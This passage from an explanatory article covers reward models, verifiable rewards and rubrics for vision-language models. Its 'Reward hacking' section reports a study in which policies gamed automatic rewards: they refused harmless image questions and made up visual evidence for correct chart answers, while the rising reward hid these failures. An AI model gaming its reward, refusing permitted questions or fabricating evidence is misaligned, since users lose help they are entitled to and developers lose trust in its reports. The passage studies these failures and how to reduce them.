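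Li, Fan and colleagues then trained a head on 3,462 pairs of the policy's own answers. An automatic check had marked one answer in each pair as right and the other as wrong. This head reduced the share of captions that mention an absent object by 5.1 percentage points compared with the policy's most likely captions. But it scored 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, below the 66.9% and 68.2% of the two heads trained on altered captions. The same object check labelled the caption pairs and measured the result, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of error.

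This seems to contradict the earlier VL-RewardBench experiment, in which judges with higher benchmark scores also selected better answers. But those judges were general models that differed greatly in ability, while the scoring heads were within a few points of each other. A large difference in benchmark accuracy probably indicates a difference in usefulness, but a small one may not. A reward model trained on a narrow set of pairs can still be the best choice if those pairs closely match the answers it has to rank.

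### Reward hacking

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, from July 2026, studies reward hacking in controlled experiments with Qwen3-VL policies of 2 to 32 billion parameters. In most of its tests, the policy is supposed to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A much larger model judges whether each answer really meets the goal, so the measured rates of reward hacking depend on that model's judgment.

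The study compares several automatic rewards. One scores only the form of the answer and favours refusals. After training with it, 42.6% of the smallest policy's answers counted as reward hacking, often because the policy refused harmless questions. A reward that also matches keywords against a reference answer reduced this to 25.5%. Reward hacking was less common in larger policies but still occurred. With the form-only reward, 54.9% of the 32-billion-parameter policy's answers were worse than before reinforcement learning.

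Training also created new failures. The study measures the rate of hacking among answers whose reward had risen since the start of training. In several settings this rate was higher than the overall rate, so the rise in reward was concentrated on bad answers. A developer who watched only the reward would have seen steady progress and missed these failures.

On questions about charts, a reward for correct formatting grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew only 1.1-fold. Rewards that depended on the answer produced over four times as much accuracy per unit of reward.

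The rewards in this study were rules and automatic checks, not models trained on human preferences, so it provides no direct evidence about narrow preference data. But a learned reward model that bases its scores mostly on the text has a similar gap between what it rewards and what developers want, and a policy could exploit that gap in the same way.

### Checking answers against a key

If a question has a short, known answer, a developer can replace the learned reward model with a check on the answer, called a verifiable reward. For a chart question whose answer is 40, the reward might be 1 for any number from 38 to 42 and 0 for anything else. For a multiple-choice question, it might be 1 for the right letter. *Multimodal Reward Hacking* describes a growing reliance on similar automated rewards, including answer matching and format checks, because human judgment is too expensive during training.

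For mathematics and charts, checking answers against a key removes much of the problem that Zhang and colleagues described. The check wasn't trained on photographs, so it can't carry anything over from them. It also doesn't have to read the chart, because whoever wrote the answer key has already done so. A long, fluent explanation gets no extra reward if the number is wrong.

The policy still has to find the right answer sometimes. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples a group of answers to each question and gives each one an advantage of

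(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If one of eight answers is right, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The right answer has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.38, so training makes the right answer more likely. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the policy learns nothing from the question. Even a perfect check therefore doesn't remove the obstacle Zhang and colleagues met with small models.

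A check on the final answer also does not test how the policy reached that answer. In one example from *Multimodal Reward Hacking*, a policy answers a chart question correctly and earns a high reward, but makes up the visual evidence for its answer. Adding a check on the evidence helped only when the check was reliable. Searching for keywords led to more hacking than matching the answer alone, while using a vision-language model to check whether the image supported the evidence led to less. The study used the keyword check on safety questions and the vision-language model on chart questions, so it did not compare them directly.

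Answer keys also can't help after the policy is deployed, because a user who uploads a new chart doesn't know the answer. Choosing among several answers then requires a learned reward model, a general judge or a majority vote. Majority voting works well for short answers, as the MathVista and MMMU results show, but it fails when the policy usually makes the same mistake.

### Answers that have no key

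For open-ended answers, developers still need a learned reward model or a rubric, which is a list of separate things a good answer should do. A judge checks each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items the answer satisfies. For an explanation of a shop's sales chart, a rubric might give 3 points for naming the third quarter as the peak, 2 for describing the fall afterwards and 1 for mentioning the units. An answer that gets the peak and the units right but misses the fall would score 4/6, or 0.67.

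A rubric limits the influence of style because no item rewards a confident tone. When an item includes the correct fact, the judge only has to compare the response with that text. But someone has to write those facts for every image, and a rubric can't list every false statement a policy might make. If an explanation of a bar chart falsely adds that sales doubled in the second quarter, the judge has to look at the bars to catch the error. A judge that relies on the text will miss it, just as a narrow reward model would.

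When a question states what the policy must prove, every attempt at the proof ends with the same conclusion, so the reward has to depend on the steps. In geometry, many steps describe relations in a figure, and VisualPRM was much less accurate on these steps than on calculations. Software can check proofs written in a formal language, but only after the figure has been translated into that language correctly.

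In a medical report, the most serious error may be a finding that the report leaves out. A reward model that relies on a text-only shortcut can't detect the omission, because the report can read well without the missing sentence. The judge can compare the report with a reference report, but two specialists may describe the same scan differently, and the reference may also have missed something. To judge medical reports, a reward model needs training pairs labeled by specialists who have looked at the image, and those labels are among the most expensive to collect.
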